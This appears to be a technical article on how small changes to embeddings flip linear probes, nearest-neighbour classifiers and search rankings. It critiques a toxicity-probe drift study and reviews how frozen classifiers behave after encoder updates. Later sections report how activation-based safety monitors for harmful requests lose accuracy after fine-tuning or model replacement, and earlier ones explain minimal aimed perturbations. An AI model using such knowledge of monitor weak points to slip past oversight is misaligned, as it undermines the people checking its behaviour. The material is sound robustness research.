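# How small changes in embeddings alter classification, diagnosis and search

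## What an embedding is and how a small change can alter a decision

An embedding is a list of numbers by which a trained model represents one text or one image. Much of the software that sorts texts and images works from embeddings alone. A large model converts each item into an embedding, and a second, far simpler program uses it to decide whether a comment is toxic, whether a tissue image shows a tumour, or which documents best match a query. If the embedding changes because someone edited the text, a different scanner took the image, or the operator replaced the model, the decision may change too. How far the embedding must move to change the decision depends mostly on geometry.

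### From a text or image to a list of numbers

An encoder is the model that produces embeddings. A text encoder splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector (an ordered list of numbers), and passes these vectors through layers that adjust each one based on the others. It then pools the resulting vectors into a single vector. Some encoders take the average. Others keep only the last token's vector, which in models that process text from left to right is the only one that can reflect the whole text. Many image encoders work in much the same way, using small image patches instead of tokens. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, a test of a toxicity classifier under simulated drift, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) represent each comment by its last token's vector, which contains 896 or 1,024 numbers. Each of these numbers rarely has a meaning on its own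 that a person could name. Training adjusts whole vectors so that similar items have similar vectors. Developers often reuse a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, as the encoder, and they call it frozen if they do not train it further for their task.

An embedding of $d$ numbers is a point in $d$-dimensional space, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point. Its length, written $\lVert z\rVert$, is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The dot product of two embeddings, $u\cdot v$, is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Dividing it by both lengths gives the cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

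Most systems normalise their embeddings, dividing each one by its length to give it length 1, so that only the direction carries information. They do this partly for convenience. OpenAI's *Embeddings FAQ* explains that its models return vectors of length 1, so the dot product equals the cosine, and ranking by cosine or by ordinary distance gives the same order. Length also seems to be of little use for comparing texts. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) compared nineteen similarity measures on nineteen encoders, and the only one that relied on length came last.

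For normalised embeddings, angle, cosine and distance can each be calculated from any of the others, since $\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,u\cdot v$ and $u\cdot v$ is the cosine of the angle. For example, a cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a distance of 0.14 and an angle of about 8 degrees.

### How software decides from an embedding

A linear probe is a classifier, usually logistic regression, that developers train on frozen embeddings with known labels. Training yields a vector of weights $w$, one per coordinate, and a constant $b$. For a new embedding $z$, the probe computes the score $s = w\cdot z+b$ and outputs one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Logistic regression also converts the score into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which is 0.5 at a score of zero. The points with score zero form the decision boundary, which is a flat surface (a line in two dimensions,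 a plane in three).

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled embeddings rather than weights. It gives a new item the label of the closest stored embedding, or the majority label among the closest few. A search engine does nearly the same computation. It embeds the query and returns the documents whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the query's.

Both of these reduce to linear probes when there are only two candidates. A query $z$ is closer to document $u$ than to document $v$ exactly when $z\cdot(u-v)>0$, which is a linear probe with $w=u-v$ and $b=0$. The geometry of the probe therefore also determines when two search results swap places.

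### Changes to the input and changes to the embedding

A perturbation is a deliberate change made to test whether the decision changes. Experimenters can perturb the input, by deleting a word or shifting some pixels, and let the encoder compute a new embedding. How far and in which direction the embedding moves then depends on the encoder, and an edit that looks negligible to a person may move it a long way or hardly at all. Experimenters can instead add numbers directly to the embedding, as Sahoo and colleagues do. This gives them exact control over the size of the change, but the new vector may not correspond to any comment that a person could write. If the label changes, that is evidence that the decision boundary is near, but it doesn't show that any real edit would cross it.

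Embeddings can also change while the input stays fixed, most obviously when a new version of the encoder replaces the old one. This is called embedding drift. *Embedding Model Determinism, big difference*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that sending the same short title to the same model twice in a row somewhat consistently gave two embeddings with a cosine similarity of only 0.968, an angle of about 14 degrees. This is one user's anecdote and may have a mundane cause, but it is a reason to check how much an embedding changes when the input and model stay the same.

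### The margin

The margin is the distance from an embedding to the decision boundary. For a linear probe it is

$$\text{margin}(z)=\frac{|w\cdot z+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

Adding a step $\delta$ to the embedding $z$ changes the score $w\cdot z+b$ by $w\cdot\delta$. Among all steps of a given length, the one that points along $w$ (or exactly against it) changes the score most, by $\lVert w\rVert$ times its length. The shortest step that brings the score to zero therefore has length $|w\cdot z+b|/\lVert w\rVert$. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives this step as $-(w\cdot z+b)\,w/\lVert w\rVert^2$. It lands exactly on the boundary, so the algorithm lengthens the final step by 2% to be sure of crossing.

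A probe's confidence is a poor guide to its margin, because the margin is the score divided by $\lVert w\rVert$. With $\lVert w\rVert=20$, an embedding 0.05 from the boundary has a score of 1 and a probability of 0.73. With $\lVert w\rVert=100$, an embedding at the same distance has a score of 5 and a probability of 0.993, but a change of just over 0.05 directly toward the boundary still flips the decision in both cases.

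For two search results, the formula becomes the difference between their cosines with the query, divided by the distance between their embeddings. If a query has cosine 0.82 with one document and 0.81 with another, and the documents have cosine 0.90 with each other, a step of 0.022 (1.3 degrees) in the query's embedding is enough to swap their ranking.

### Aimed steps and random steps

A step of length $r$ straight towards the boundary brings the embedding $r$ closer to it, the most that any step of that length can. A random step of the same length has components along $d$ perpendicular axes, one of which points at the boundary. The squares of these components add up to $r^2$, and because the direction is random, each square has the same average, $r^2/d$. A random step therefore typically moves the embedding only about $r/\sqrt d$ towards or away from the boundary.

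For an embedding with $d=768$, a common size, a margin of 0.05 and $b=0$, an aimed step of just over 0.05 flips the label and turns the embedding by about 2.9 degrees. Because $b=0$, rescaling the embedding to length 1 afterwards cannot alter the label. Random noise needs a length of $0.05\times\sqrt{768}\approx 1.4$ for its typical shift along the critical axis to reach 0.05. Such noise is longer than the embedding and turns it by about 54 degrees. Even then, only one random draw in six flips the label, because half of the draws push the embedding away from the boundary and many of the others fall short.

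Researchers often give the size of random noise as the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the number added to each coordinate, which is much smaller than the length of the whole step. Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, proves that a vector of $d$ independent normal numbers with standard deviation 1 has an expected length within $1/\sqrt d$ of $\sqrt d$, and that the variance of the length is at most 2 for any $d$. In his simulation with 10,000 dimensions, the average length was 100.03. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate therefore has length about $\sigma\sqrt d$. Wegner also derives the variance of such noise along a fixed direction, which implies that the typical shift towards or away from the boundary is $\sigma$, in agreement with the $r/\sqrt d$ rule.

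The natural comparison for $\sigma$ is the size of the embedding's coordinates. In a normalised embedding of 768 numbers, these are typically around $1/\sqrt{768}\approx 0.036$, so noise with $\sigma=0.036$ is about as long as the embedding. The table converts some values for the example above.

| Change to the embedding ($d=768$, margin 0.05, $b=0$) | Length | Angle turned | Labels that flip |
|---|---|---|---|
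| Aimed step | 0.05 | 2.9° | all |
| Random noise, σ = 0.001 | 0.028 | 1.6° | practically none |
| Random noise, σ = 0.01 | 0.28 | 15° | fewer than one in a million |
| Random noise, σ = 0.02 | 0.55 | 29° | 0.6% |
| Random noise, σ = 0.05 | 1.4 | 54° | 16% |

Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin write in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* that what counts as a small change to a vector is a matter of choice. They point out that if every coordinate may change by a small amount $\epsilon$, a deliberately chosen change can move a linear score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum can be large when there are hundreds of coordinates.

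Measurements also show the gap between aimed and random steps. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten fours from fives, using pixel images scaled to length 1. The average aimed step that flipped a label was 0.08. Random steps could be as long as 0.97, on average, before more than 1% of them flipped it. That is longer than the average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other digit, which was 0.72. The ratio of random to aimed step length is 12, lower than $\sqrt d$, which is 28 for these images of 784 pixels. The 1% criterion accounts for the difference, because a normally distributed shift exceeds 2.33 standard deviations one time in a hundred, and 28 divided by 2.33 is 12.

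Aimed steps can be even smaller, relative to the input, when they change the pixels of an image given to a deep network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate the network by a linear classifier around the current image, take the shortest step across that classifier's boundary, and repeat until the network's label changes. The average change needed to fool GoogLeNet, an image classifier of that period, was 0.19% of the image's length as a vector.

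In practice, changes are seldom purely random or perfectly aimed. A new scanner, for example, isn't designed to fool a probe, but it may well push many embeddings in related directions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, analyse an intermediate case, in which the step can be aimed, but only within a randomly chosen subspace of $m$ dimensions. The step must then be about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the margin. If $m$ is 1% of $d$, the factor is ten, so in the worked example a step of about 0.5 would be enough to change the decision, instead of 1.4. They extend the result to slightly curved boundaries. A real shift need not lie in a random subspace, and one that lines up with $w$ is as effective as an aimed step. Testing with random noise alone can therefore make a system look far safer than it is, and Bastounis and colleagues consider such tests insufficient.

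### Crowded embeddings

An angle of 3 degrees is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the embeddings were to begin with. Many encoders place their outputs in a narrow range of directions, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated inputs have a high cosine similarity. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) measured anisotropy for words as the average cosine similarity between randomly sampled representations, where a value closer to 1 means stronger anisotropy. If embeddings were spread evenly over all directions, the average would be 0, and with 768 dimensions most pairs would fall within about 0.07 of it. The spread is much wider in low dimensions, as *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) illustrates with 16 dimensions.

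*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) pairs this average with a second measure, the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of the vectors. For normalised embeddings the second is just the square root of the first. Let $m$ be the mean of $n$ normalised embeddings $z_1,\dots,z_n$. Then

$$\lVert m\rVert^2 = m\cdot m=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} z_i\cdot z_j ,$$

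and the right-hand side is the average cosine over all pairs (it includes each embedding paired with itself, which hardly matters when $n$ is large). The embeddings' average squared distance from their mean is $1-\lVert m\rVert^2$. So if the average cosine is 0.99, the embeddings share a common vector of length 0.995 and typically lie only 0.1 away from it. Everything that distinguishes one text from another sits in that last 0.1. Margins have to fit in there too: for a boundary that passes through the mean, the average squared margin cannot exceed 0.01.

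When an encoder crowds its embeddings together, the raw cosine between the embeddings before and after an edit proves little. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* gives the example of a word whose representations in different contexts have an average cosine of 0.95. Those representations seem nearly identical, but if random pairs of words average 0.99, they are further apart, on average, than the representations of unrelated words. Crowding doesn't necessarily make a classifier fragile, though, because an encoder that squeezes all its outputs together probably also shrinks the changes that ordinary edits produce.

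Average cosine has its own weaknesses as a measure of crowding. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) traces the high cosines to a few coordinates with very large values, rather than to the space as a whole. *IsoScore* (2021) argues that average cosine mainly reflects the mean of the data. Subtracting the mean from every embedding lowers the average to about 0, even if the embeddings still vary along only a few directions. In the embeddings of GPT-2, an early language model, the coordinates of the mean ranged from −32 to 198. Longer texts also have embeddings that are closer together, according to work that *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) reviews. Crowding is not universal, either. Parupudi measured how far the variance concentrates in a few directions and found that the embeddings from encoders fine-tuned for search tend to be well spread.

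### Flips and errors

The flip rate is the share of cases whose predicted label differs before and after a perturbation. Computing it doesn't require the correct labels, which is convenient but makes the rate easy to misread. A flip is an error only if the correct answer did not change. Deleting "no" from "no fever" is a tiny edit to a medical note, but it may change the correct diagnosis, in which case the prediction should change too.

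The 2015 paper by Fawzi and colleagues gives a toy example of how a small change can alter a decision. Each image shows one line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other, and the images with vertical lines are also very slightly brighter. A linear classifier can label every original image correctly from brightness alone, but slightly dimming an image with a vertical line, by a step of length 0.1, makes the classifier mislabel it. A quadratic classifier that responds to the line's orientation also labels every original image correctly, but its label flips only after a step of about 0.71. A step that large alters the line itself, so the correct answer is changing too.

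Even when the correct answer stays the same, a flip may be an improvement. In a task with two labels, it either corrects a mistake or introduces one. Accuracy can therefore stay the same at a flip rate of 10% if the perturbation corrects as many predictions as it makes wrong. Sometimes the correct answer changes but the predicted label does not, and the resulting mistake counts as stability in the flip rate.

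Many experiments instead report ROC-AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. Computing ROC-AUC requires correct labels, but it depends only on the order of the scores, not on where the boundary lies. Adding the same vector $v$ to every embedding, without rescaling, changes every score by the same amount, $w\cdot v$. The order stays the same, so ROC-AUC does not change, but every embedding that the shift moves across the boundary gets a different predicted label.

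## A toxicity classifier tested with simulated drift

When an operator replaces the language model behind a toxicity probe, the probe may no longer fit the new embeddings. Sahoo and colleagues simulated this drift by altering the embeddings of test comments. They report that a change of about 1 degree reduced the probe's performance to chance, and that the probe made most of its mistakes with high confidence. However, their formula for random noise implies a rotation of about 31 degrees. Two of the three kinds of drift they tested should also have hardly affected the ranking of the comments.

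### The classifier and the simulated drift

Sahoo and colleagues took 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, a public collection of comments on news articles with human ratings for toxicity. Half were toxic, meaning they were rated 0.5 or higher. The researchers used 7,000 comments for training, 1,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. Each embedding was the last token's vector from a Qwen language model, normalised to length 1.

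The researchers standardised the embeddings before training the probe, a logistic regression. They subtracted each coordinate's average over the training comments and divided the result by that coordinate's standard deviation. Every coordinate then varies by a similar amount, so none dominates just because its values are large. They used the same averages and standard deviations to standardise every later embedding, including the altered ones.

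They then kept the probe fixed and altered the embeddings in three ways. In each case a number $\sigma$ sets the size of the change, and the altered embedding is rescaled to length 1:

- Gaussian drift adds a separate random number, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every coordinate of every embedding. It stands in for training noise or for storing a model's weights at lower precision.
- Directional drift adds the same vector $\sigma v$ to every embedding, where $v$ has length 1 and a random direction. It stands in for a systematic shift caused by fine-tuning.
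- Subspace drift replaces each embedding $z$ with $\cos\theta\,z+\sin\theta\,Qz$, where $Q$ is a random rotation, the same for all embeddings, and $\theta$ is $\sigma$ times 90 degrees. It stands in for a change of architecture.

The size of the drift rose in equal steps from 0 to 0.10 or 0.15, over six or eight simulated versions of the model, which the paper calls checkpoints. No step involved a new model.

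### The reported collapse

Without drift, the probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.85 to 0.90. With $\sigma$ between 0.02 and 0.028, it fell to about 0.50. Depending on the settings, $\sigma$ changed in steps of 0.014 to 0.03, so each run had at most one altered checkpoint below 0.02. These steps are too coarse to show where the decline begins or whether it is as sudden as Sahoo and colleagues suggest.

They also measured confidence, which is the larger of the two probabilities that the probe assigns to "toxic" and "not toxic", so it can't be lower than 0.5. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence of at least 0.8. They call these confident errors silent failures, because an operator who monitored confidence alone would notice little.

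The expected calibration error rose from 1.2% to 22.6%. To calculate it, predictions were sorted into five bands by confidence. The error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bands, with more weight given to bands with more predictions.

### Why wrong predictions can have high confidence

A probe's confidence depends only on how far the score is from zero, not on whether the embedding resembles those in the training data. Suppose a toxic comment has a score of 2, which gives a probability of 0.88 that it is toxic. If noise lowers the score by 4, to −2, the probe gives a probability of 0.88 that the comment is harmless. When the noise is much larger than the original scores, toxic and harmless comments alike get large scores, some positive and some negative.

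At that point the probe is right about half the time at every level of confidence, so the share of errors made with high confidence equals the share of all predictions made with high confidence. The 72% therefore adds no evidence of failure beyond the ROC-AUC of 0.50. It does show that average confidence is a poor way to detect this failure, which a small set of labeled comments would reveal at once.

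### The size of the noise

By the $\sigma\sqrt d$ rule, Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.02$ in 896 dimensions has length $0.02\times\sqrt{896}\approx 0.60$. This noise is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so it turns the embedding by an angle with a tangent of about 0.60, or 31 degrees. The cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings is 0.86. Sahoo and colleagues do not make this conversion, but it follows from their formula. A 1-degree turn would require a $\sigma$ of only about 0.0006.

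Their figure of "about 1 degree" is right if 0.02 is the length of the whole change, as it is under directional drift. They may have carried the angle over from there to the Gaussian case. The same value of $\sigma$ means very different things under the three kinds of drift:

| σ | Gaussian drift | Directional drift | Subspace drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 31° | 1.1° | 1.8° |
| 0.028 | 40° | 1.6° | 2.5° |
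| 0.15 | 77° | 8.5° | 13.5° |

Sahoo and colleagues give 896 dimensions for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and 1,024 for the larger Qwen3-4B. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, list 1,024 and 2,560 for the same models. Sahoo and colleagues either used other models or gave the wrong dimensions. If the dimensions are wrong, correcting them would increase the angle to 33 degrees for Qwen3-0.6B and 45 degrees for Qwen3-4B.

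### The signal-to-noise argument

Sahoo and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the collapse. They divide the square of the probe's score by the variance that the noise adds to it:

$$\text{SNR}=\frac{|w\cdot z+b|^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2\sigma^2}.$$

They assume a typical score of 1 and a weight vector of length $\sqrt d$, which reduces the ratio to $1/(d\sigma^2)$. For $d=896$ and $\sigma=0.02$, the ratio is 2.79. They argue that classification falls to chance when the ratio is below about 3.

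But a ratio of 2.79 is far too high to reduce the probe to chance, which would require noise to flip the label close to 50% of the time. At this ratio, the score is $\sqrt{2.79}\approx 1.67$ standard deviations of the noise away from zero. Normally distributed noise pushes the score past zero, and so flips the label, only about 5% of the time. Even at $\sigma=0.15$, the largest value in the experiment, the formula implies that only 41% of typical cases flip.

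The argument also compares the noise with the score as if the probe worked directly on the normalised embeddings, but standardisation first divides each coordinate by its standard deviation.

### How standardising can enlarge the noise

Whether noise of 0.02 per coordinate is large depends on how much each coordinate normally varies between comments. If the average cosine similarity between embeddings is $c$, their average squared distance from the mean is $1-c$. If this is spread equally over $d$ coordinates, each has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(1-c)/d}$. With $c=0.9$ and $d=896$, that is about 0.011, so the noise is nearly twice the normal variation.

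The value of 0.9 is an assumption, though a reasonable one for Qwen models. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports average cosines above 0.90 between unrelated questions for several of them, including 0.979 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Holmström and colleagues found values of 0.99 or more in some layers of Qwen3 models, but the values dropped sharply in the last two layers. If the toxicity probe used the final layer, as is common, the average cosine between its embeddings may have been below 0.9.

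To estimate how the noise should affect ROC-AUC, we can convert ROC-AUC into a distance between classes, as Tsatsos (2026) does in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. The conversion assumes that the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, so a ROC-AUC of 0.85 means that the average scores of the two classes are 1.47 standard deviations apart. Noise widens both distributions without moving their averages further apart, so they overlap more. If the noise is $r$ times the ordinary spread, the distance in standard deviations shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1+r^2}$. The table applies this to Gaussian drift with $\sigma=0.02$, assuming that the embeddings vary equally in all 896 directions.

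| Average cosine | Spread of each coordinate | Noise divided by spread | Expected ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.033 | 0.6 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.024 | 0.8 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.011 | 1.9 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.003 | 6.0 | 0.57 |

Crowding therefore makes the same noise much more harmful, but even at an average cosine of 0.99 this simple estimate stays above 0.50.

Standardising does not affect these numbers. If every coordinate has the same spread, dividing by it scales the signal and the noise equally. Standardising matters when spreads differ, as they often do in language models, where a few coordinates can have very large values. A coordinate with a spread of only 0.001 still receives noise of 0.02. After standardising, its ordinary variation becomes 1 and the noise becomes 20. Without standardising, a probe would need a very large weight to use such a coordinate, and logistic regression normally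 penalises large weights. Standardising removes the need for a large weight, so the probe may come to rely on the coordinates that the noise overwhelms.

A ROC-AUC near 0.50 under Gaussian drift is therefore believable. It would show that a standardised probe can fail when independent noise rotates its inputs by 31 degrees, which is much less surprising than a failure at 1 degree.

### Why a shared shift or rotation should do little

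Directional drift is harder to reconcile with the reported collapse. A shift shared by all embeddings leaves ROC-AUC unchanged, with or without standardising. Rescaling to length 1 does change the order of the comments slightly, because it divides the embeddings by slightly different lengths. At $\sigma=0.15$ those lengths typically vary by half a percent or less.

The predicted labels could still change. With an average cosine of 0.9 and equal variation in all directions, a shift with $\sigma=0.15$ typically moves the scores by about half their standard deviation, and one with $\sigma=0.02$ by about 6%. This could lower accuracy, and a large enough shift would give every comment the same label, making accuracy 50% on balanced data. But ROC-AUC would stay near its original value.

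Subspace drift should also have a small effect. At $\sigma=0.15$ the angle is 13.5 degrees, so the rotated part $\sin\theta\,Qz$ has length $\sin\theta=0.23$. It moves each of the 896 coordinates by only about 0.008, less than half as much as Gaussian drift does at $\sigma=0.02$. If the embeddings are crowded, they share a large common vector that $Q$ always rotates in the same way, so most of the movement is the same for all of them. Drift shrinks the differences between embeddings to 97% of their original size and adds a rotated copy of each difference, scaled to 23%. If the embeddings vary equally in all directions, ROC-AUC falls from 0.85 to about 0.84.

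Uneven variation could increase the loss, since the rotation might mix a high-variation direction into one that the probe depends on. But at $\sigma=0.02$, lowering ROC-AUC even to 0.55 would require the embeddings to vary about 260 times less along the probe's direction than along a typical one. The equations as written do not explain a collapse under directional or subspace drift of the sizes that Sahoo and colleagues report.

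The code Sahoo and colleagues ran may have differed from their equations. One reason to suspect this is that their equation for training the probe weighs the penalty on large weights at 1.0 against the average loss per comment. They describe this as the default in scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, but the library's default weighs the penalty against the total loss, which makes it about 14,000 times weaker for 7,000 comments. Only the code that ran the experiment could show how large the changes were and how the probe processed them.

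### Whether the confidence figures agree

Sahoo and colleagues report that 38.4% of the samples were confident errors when accuracy was 51.7%. At that accuracy, 48.3% of the samples were errors, so about 80% of the errors were confident. If 72% of the errors had been confident, they would have made up 34.8% of the samples. The 72% and 38.4% figures may describe different sizes or kinds of drift, but they can't both describe the same set of predictions.

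The reported average confidence, 0.73 over all predictions, is hard to reconcile with either percentage. Confident errors have a confidence of at least 0.8 and all others at least 0.5, so the errors must average at least 0.72 if 72% are confident, and at least 0.74 if 80% are. For the overall average to be 0.73, either nearly all the confident errors would have to lie just above 0.8 and the rest near 0.5, or the probe would have to be less confident when it was right than when it was wrong. The average fits better with the reported calibration error of 22.6%. That error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy (51.7%), which is 21.3 percentage points.

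The fall in confidence is puzzling too. Under Gaussian drift, lowering ROC-AUC from 0.85 to even 0.55 takes noise about eight times the ordinary spread of the scores. Noise that large pushes most scores much further from zero, which should raise average confidence from 0.85 to roughly 0.97, but in the experiment it fell to 0.73. If the ROC-AUC and confidence figures describe the same predictions, something other than the noise in the equations must have reduced the scores.

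These inconsistencies make 72% an unreliable estimate of how often a probe is wrong with high confidence. They don't affect the general point that this can happen, which follows from how logistic regression computes probabilities.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

Sahoo and colleagues also compared embeddings from a base model, trained only to predict text, with embeddings from an instruction-tuned model, trained further to follow requests. They report that the toxic and harmless comments were 20% less separable in the instruction-tuned model's embeddings and conclude that aligned systems are harder to safeguard.

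The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the base model has 0.6 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned model has 4 billion. Size, instruction tuning or some other difference between the models could have caused the gap. A fair test would compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model.

One of their measures of separability, the silhouette score, compares each embedding's average distance to its own class with its average distance to the other class. It weights every coordinate equally, whereas a probe can rely on the few directions that distinguish the classes. In a simple case with equal variation in 896 directions, two classes that a probe separates with a ROC-AUC of 0.85 have a silhouette score of about 0.0006. A 20% difference in such a small score would be weak evidence of how well a probe works.

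Tsatsos compared instruction-tuned models with base models of equal size, using probes that detect harmful requests in four model families. Probes trained on the instruction-tuned models did slightly better in all four, by 0.016 to 0.052 in ROC-AUC. On a separate set of prompts, they did better in three families and slightly worse in one, scoring 0.735 against 0.747 for the base model. The probes averaged the last eight tokens, from layers chosen for the task, and the texts were chatbot requests rather than comments. Still, the results show no sign of a general penalty from instruction tuning.

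*Represented but misread* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It tested whether probes could detect a text's authorship before and after post-training, the training that turns a base model into a finished assistant. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, the probes did worse after post-training in four of six model families on at least one collection of texts. At positions within the text, probes moved from the base model to the final one performed almost as well. The toxicity probe used the last token of the comment, which is part of the text, so the weaker results at the answer position may not apply to it.

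### What the authors leave open

Sahoo and colleagues don't know whether the failure is specific to logistic regression, whether other ways of aligning a model would reduce separability, or how far the results extend to areas such as medicine and code safety. They also ask whether an operator could catch the failure by monitoring the lengths of the embeddings. This might work, since Gaussian drift at $\sigma=0.02$ makes an embedding about 17% longer. The operator would have to measure the length before normalising, because normalising removes the difference.

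Their most important caveat is that they do not know how large drift is in real model updates. They tested no real update, and adding independent noise to every coordinate may not resemble one closely. Tsatsos applied standardised probes, unchanged, to eight real successors of the models they were trained on. ROC-AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053, although the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees.

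## What happens when the embedding model is replaced

Some real updates do less damage than the simulated drift. Fine-tuning typically lowers a frozen probe's ROC-AUC by a few hundredths, and moderately reducing numerical precision lowers it even less. Switching to a separately trained encoder can do more damage than the simulated drift, because the old classifier or index receives vectors whose coordinates have different meanings.

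### Fine-tuning the encoder

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and applied them unchanged to updated versions of both. The probes used the last token's vector at six depths to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations or requests a model should refuse.

Some of the updates used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices without changing the original weights. The median change in ROC-AUC was −0.037 with LoRA and −0.057 with QLoRA, which does the same on a model with weights compressed to 4 bits. Sahoo and colleagues reported a loss of about 0.35 at $\sigma=0.02$, six to nine times as large.

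The losses varied widely around these medians. ROC-AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of the LoRA tests and 54% of the QLoRA tests. In 14% of each, it ended below 0.70, although every probe had started at 0.75 or higher. Across all updates, the median loss was 0.089 for probes that detect personal information and 0.005 for probes that detect requests that should be refused. ROC-AUC also understates the harm to a monitor that must raise few false alarms. For harmful requests, the median loss in ROC-AUC was 0.024, but the share of harmful requests caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points.

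The successors that Tsatsos tested had gone through much heavier training, yet the probes performed almost as well on them. The task may explain this, since Duan's most stable probes used the same collection of prompts. For the four successors trained on answers from a stronger model (distillation), the cosine similarity between a prompt's old and new activations was 0.79 to 0.96, an angle of 16 to 38 degrees. The simulated noise at $\sigma=0.02$ turned embeddings by 31 degrees, within that range. The comparison is rough because a few large coordinates can dominate such cosines, but it suggests that the angle alone is a poor predictor of the damage.

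If the classes form two round clouds of equal spread, and the direction between them turns by $\theta$, a frozen probe keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of their separation. For the distilled models, this predicts 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Some of the turning was probably perpendicular to the probes' weights, and such movement doesn't change their scores.

But decisions can change even when ROC-AUC is stable. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) therefore measures the false-positive rate at the old threshold. That rate stayed within the study's twofold limit when Qwen2.5-7B was replaced with its instruction-tuned version.

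Sometimes fine-tuning also makes the information harder to read. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A probe retrained at the final checkpoint reached 0.792, recovering only about half of the drop.

### Switching to a different encoder

Yang and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Version Compatibility of TESSERA Embeddings Through Lightweight Translation*, tested a classifier on embeddings from a different version of the encoder than the one it was trained on. The encoder, TESSERA, summarises a year of satellite data for each 10-metre square as 128 numbers. Yang and Feng trained the classifier to identify four types of land cover from version 2 embeddings, and it reached an accuracy of 0.937 at new sites. When they gave it version 1.1 embeddings of the same places, accuracy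 fell to 0.061. In a typical upgrade, an old classifier receives new embeddings instead, but the mismatch is the same. The software raises no error, because both versions produce 128 numbers.

Random guessing among four classes would give an accuracy of 0.25. An accuracy of 0.061 suggests that the classifier put nearly every place into one or two uncommon classes, which can happen when all embeddings shift together.

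### Why the coordinates differ

Many encoders learn from dot products. Training raises the dot product of items that belong together and lowers it for items that don't. If $Q$ is a rotation, then

$$(Qu)\cdot(Qv)=u\cdot v,$$

so an encoder that outputs $Qz$ for every text satisfies this objective exactly as well as one that outputs $z$. Chance, such as the random starting weights, helps determine which of them training produces. Both encoders place the same texts close together and return the same search results, provided that queries and documents come from the same encoder. A probe, however, attaches its weights to particular coordinates.

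A probe in two dimensions with $w=(1,0)$ and $b=0$ labels a comment toxic if the first coordinate of its embedding is positive. Suppose the new encoder's embeddings are the old ones rotated by 90 degrees, so that $(x,y)$ becomes $(-y,x)$.

| Comment | Old embedding | Old score | New embedding | Old probe on new embedding | After the inverse rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, toxic | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 (wrong) | 0.8 |
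| B, toxic | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C, harmless | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| D, harmless | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.6 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 (wrong) | −0.6 |

The old probe now classifies half the comments correctly, which is no better than chance, although the distances between comments are unchanged. Applying the inverse rotation, from $(x,y)$ to $(y,-x)$, to the new embeddings restores all four original scores. Rotating the probe's weights to $Qw=(0,1)$ instead has the same effect. If the embeddings had been rotated by 180 degrees, the old probe would have misclassified every comment.

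Real encoders differ by more than a rotation. In *When the Bill Falls*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed the rotation that best maps one encoder's document vectors onto another's. The closest fit between two different models was from e5-base to bge-base. If all vectors have length 1, their figure implies an average cosine of about 0.84 after the rotation, so the two models' vectors for the same document are still about 32 degrees apart. No rotation can remove this remaining difference, because the two models relate the texts to each other differently.

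### Storing numbers at lower precision

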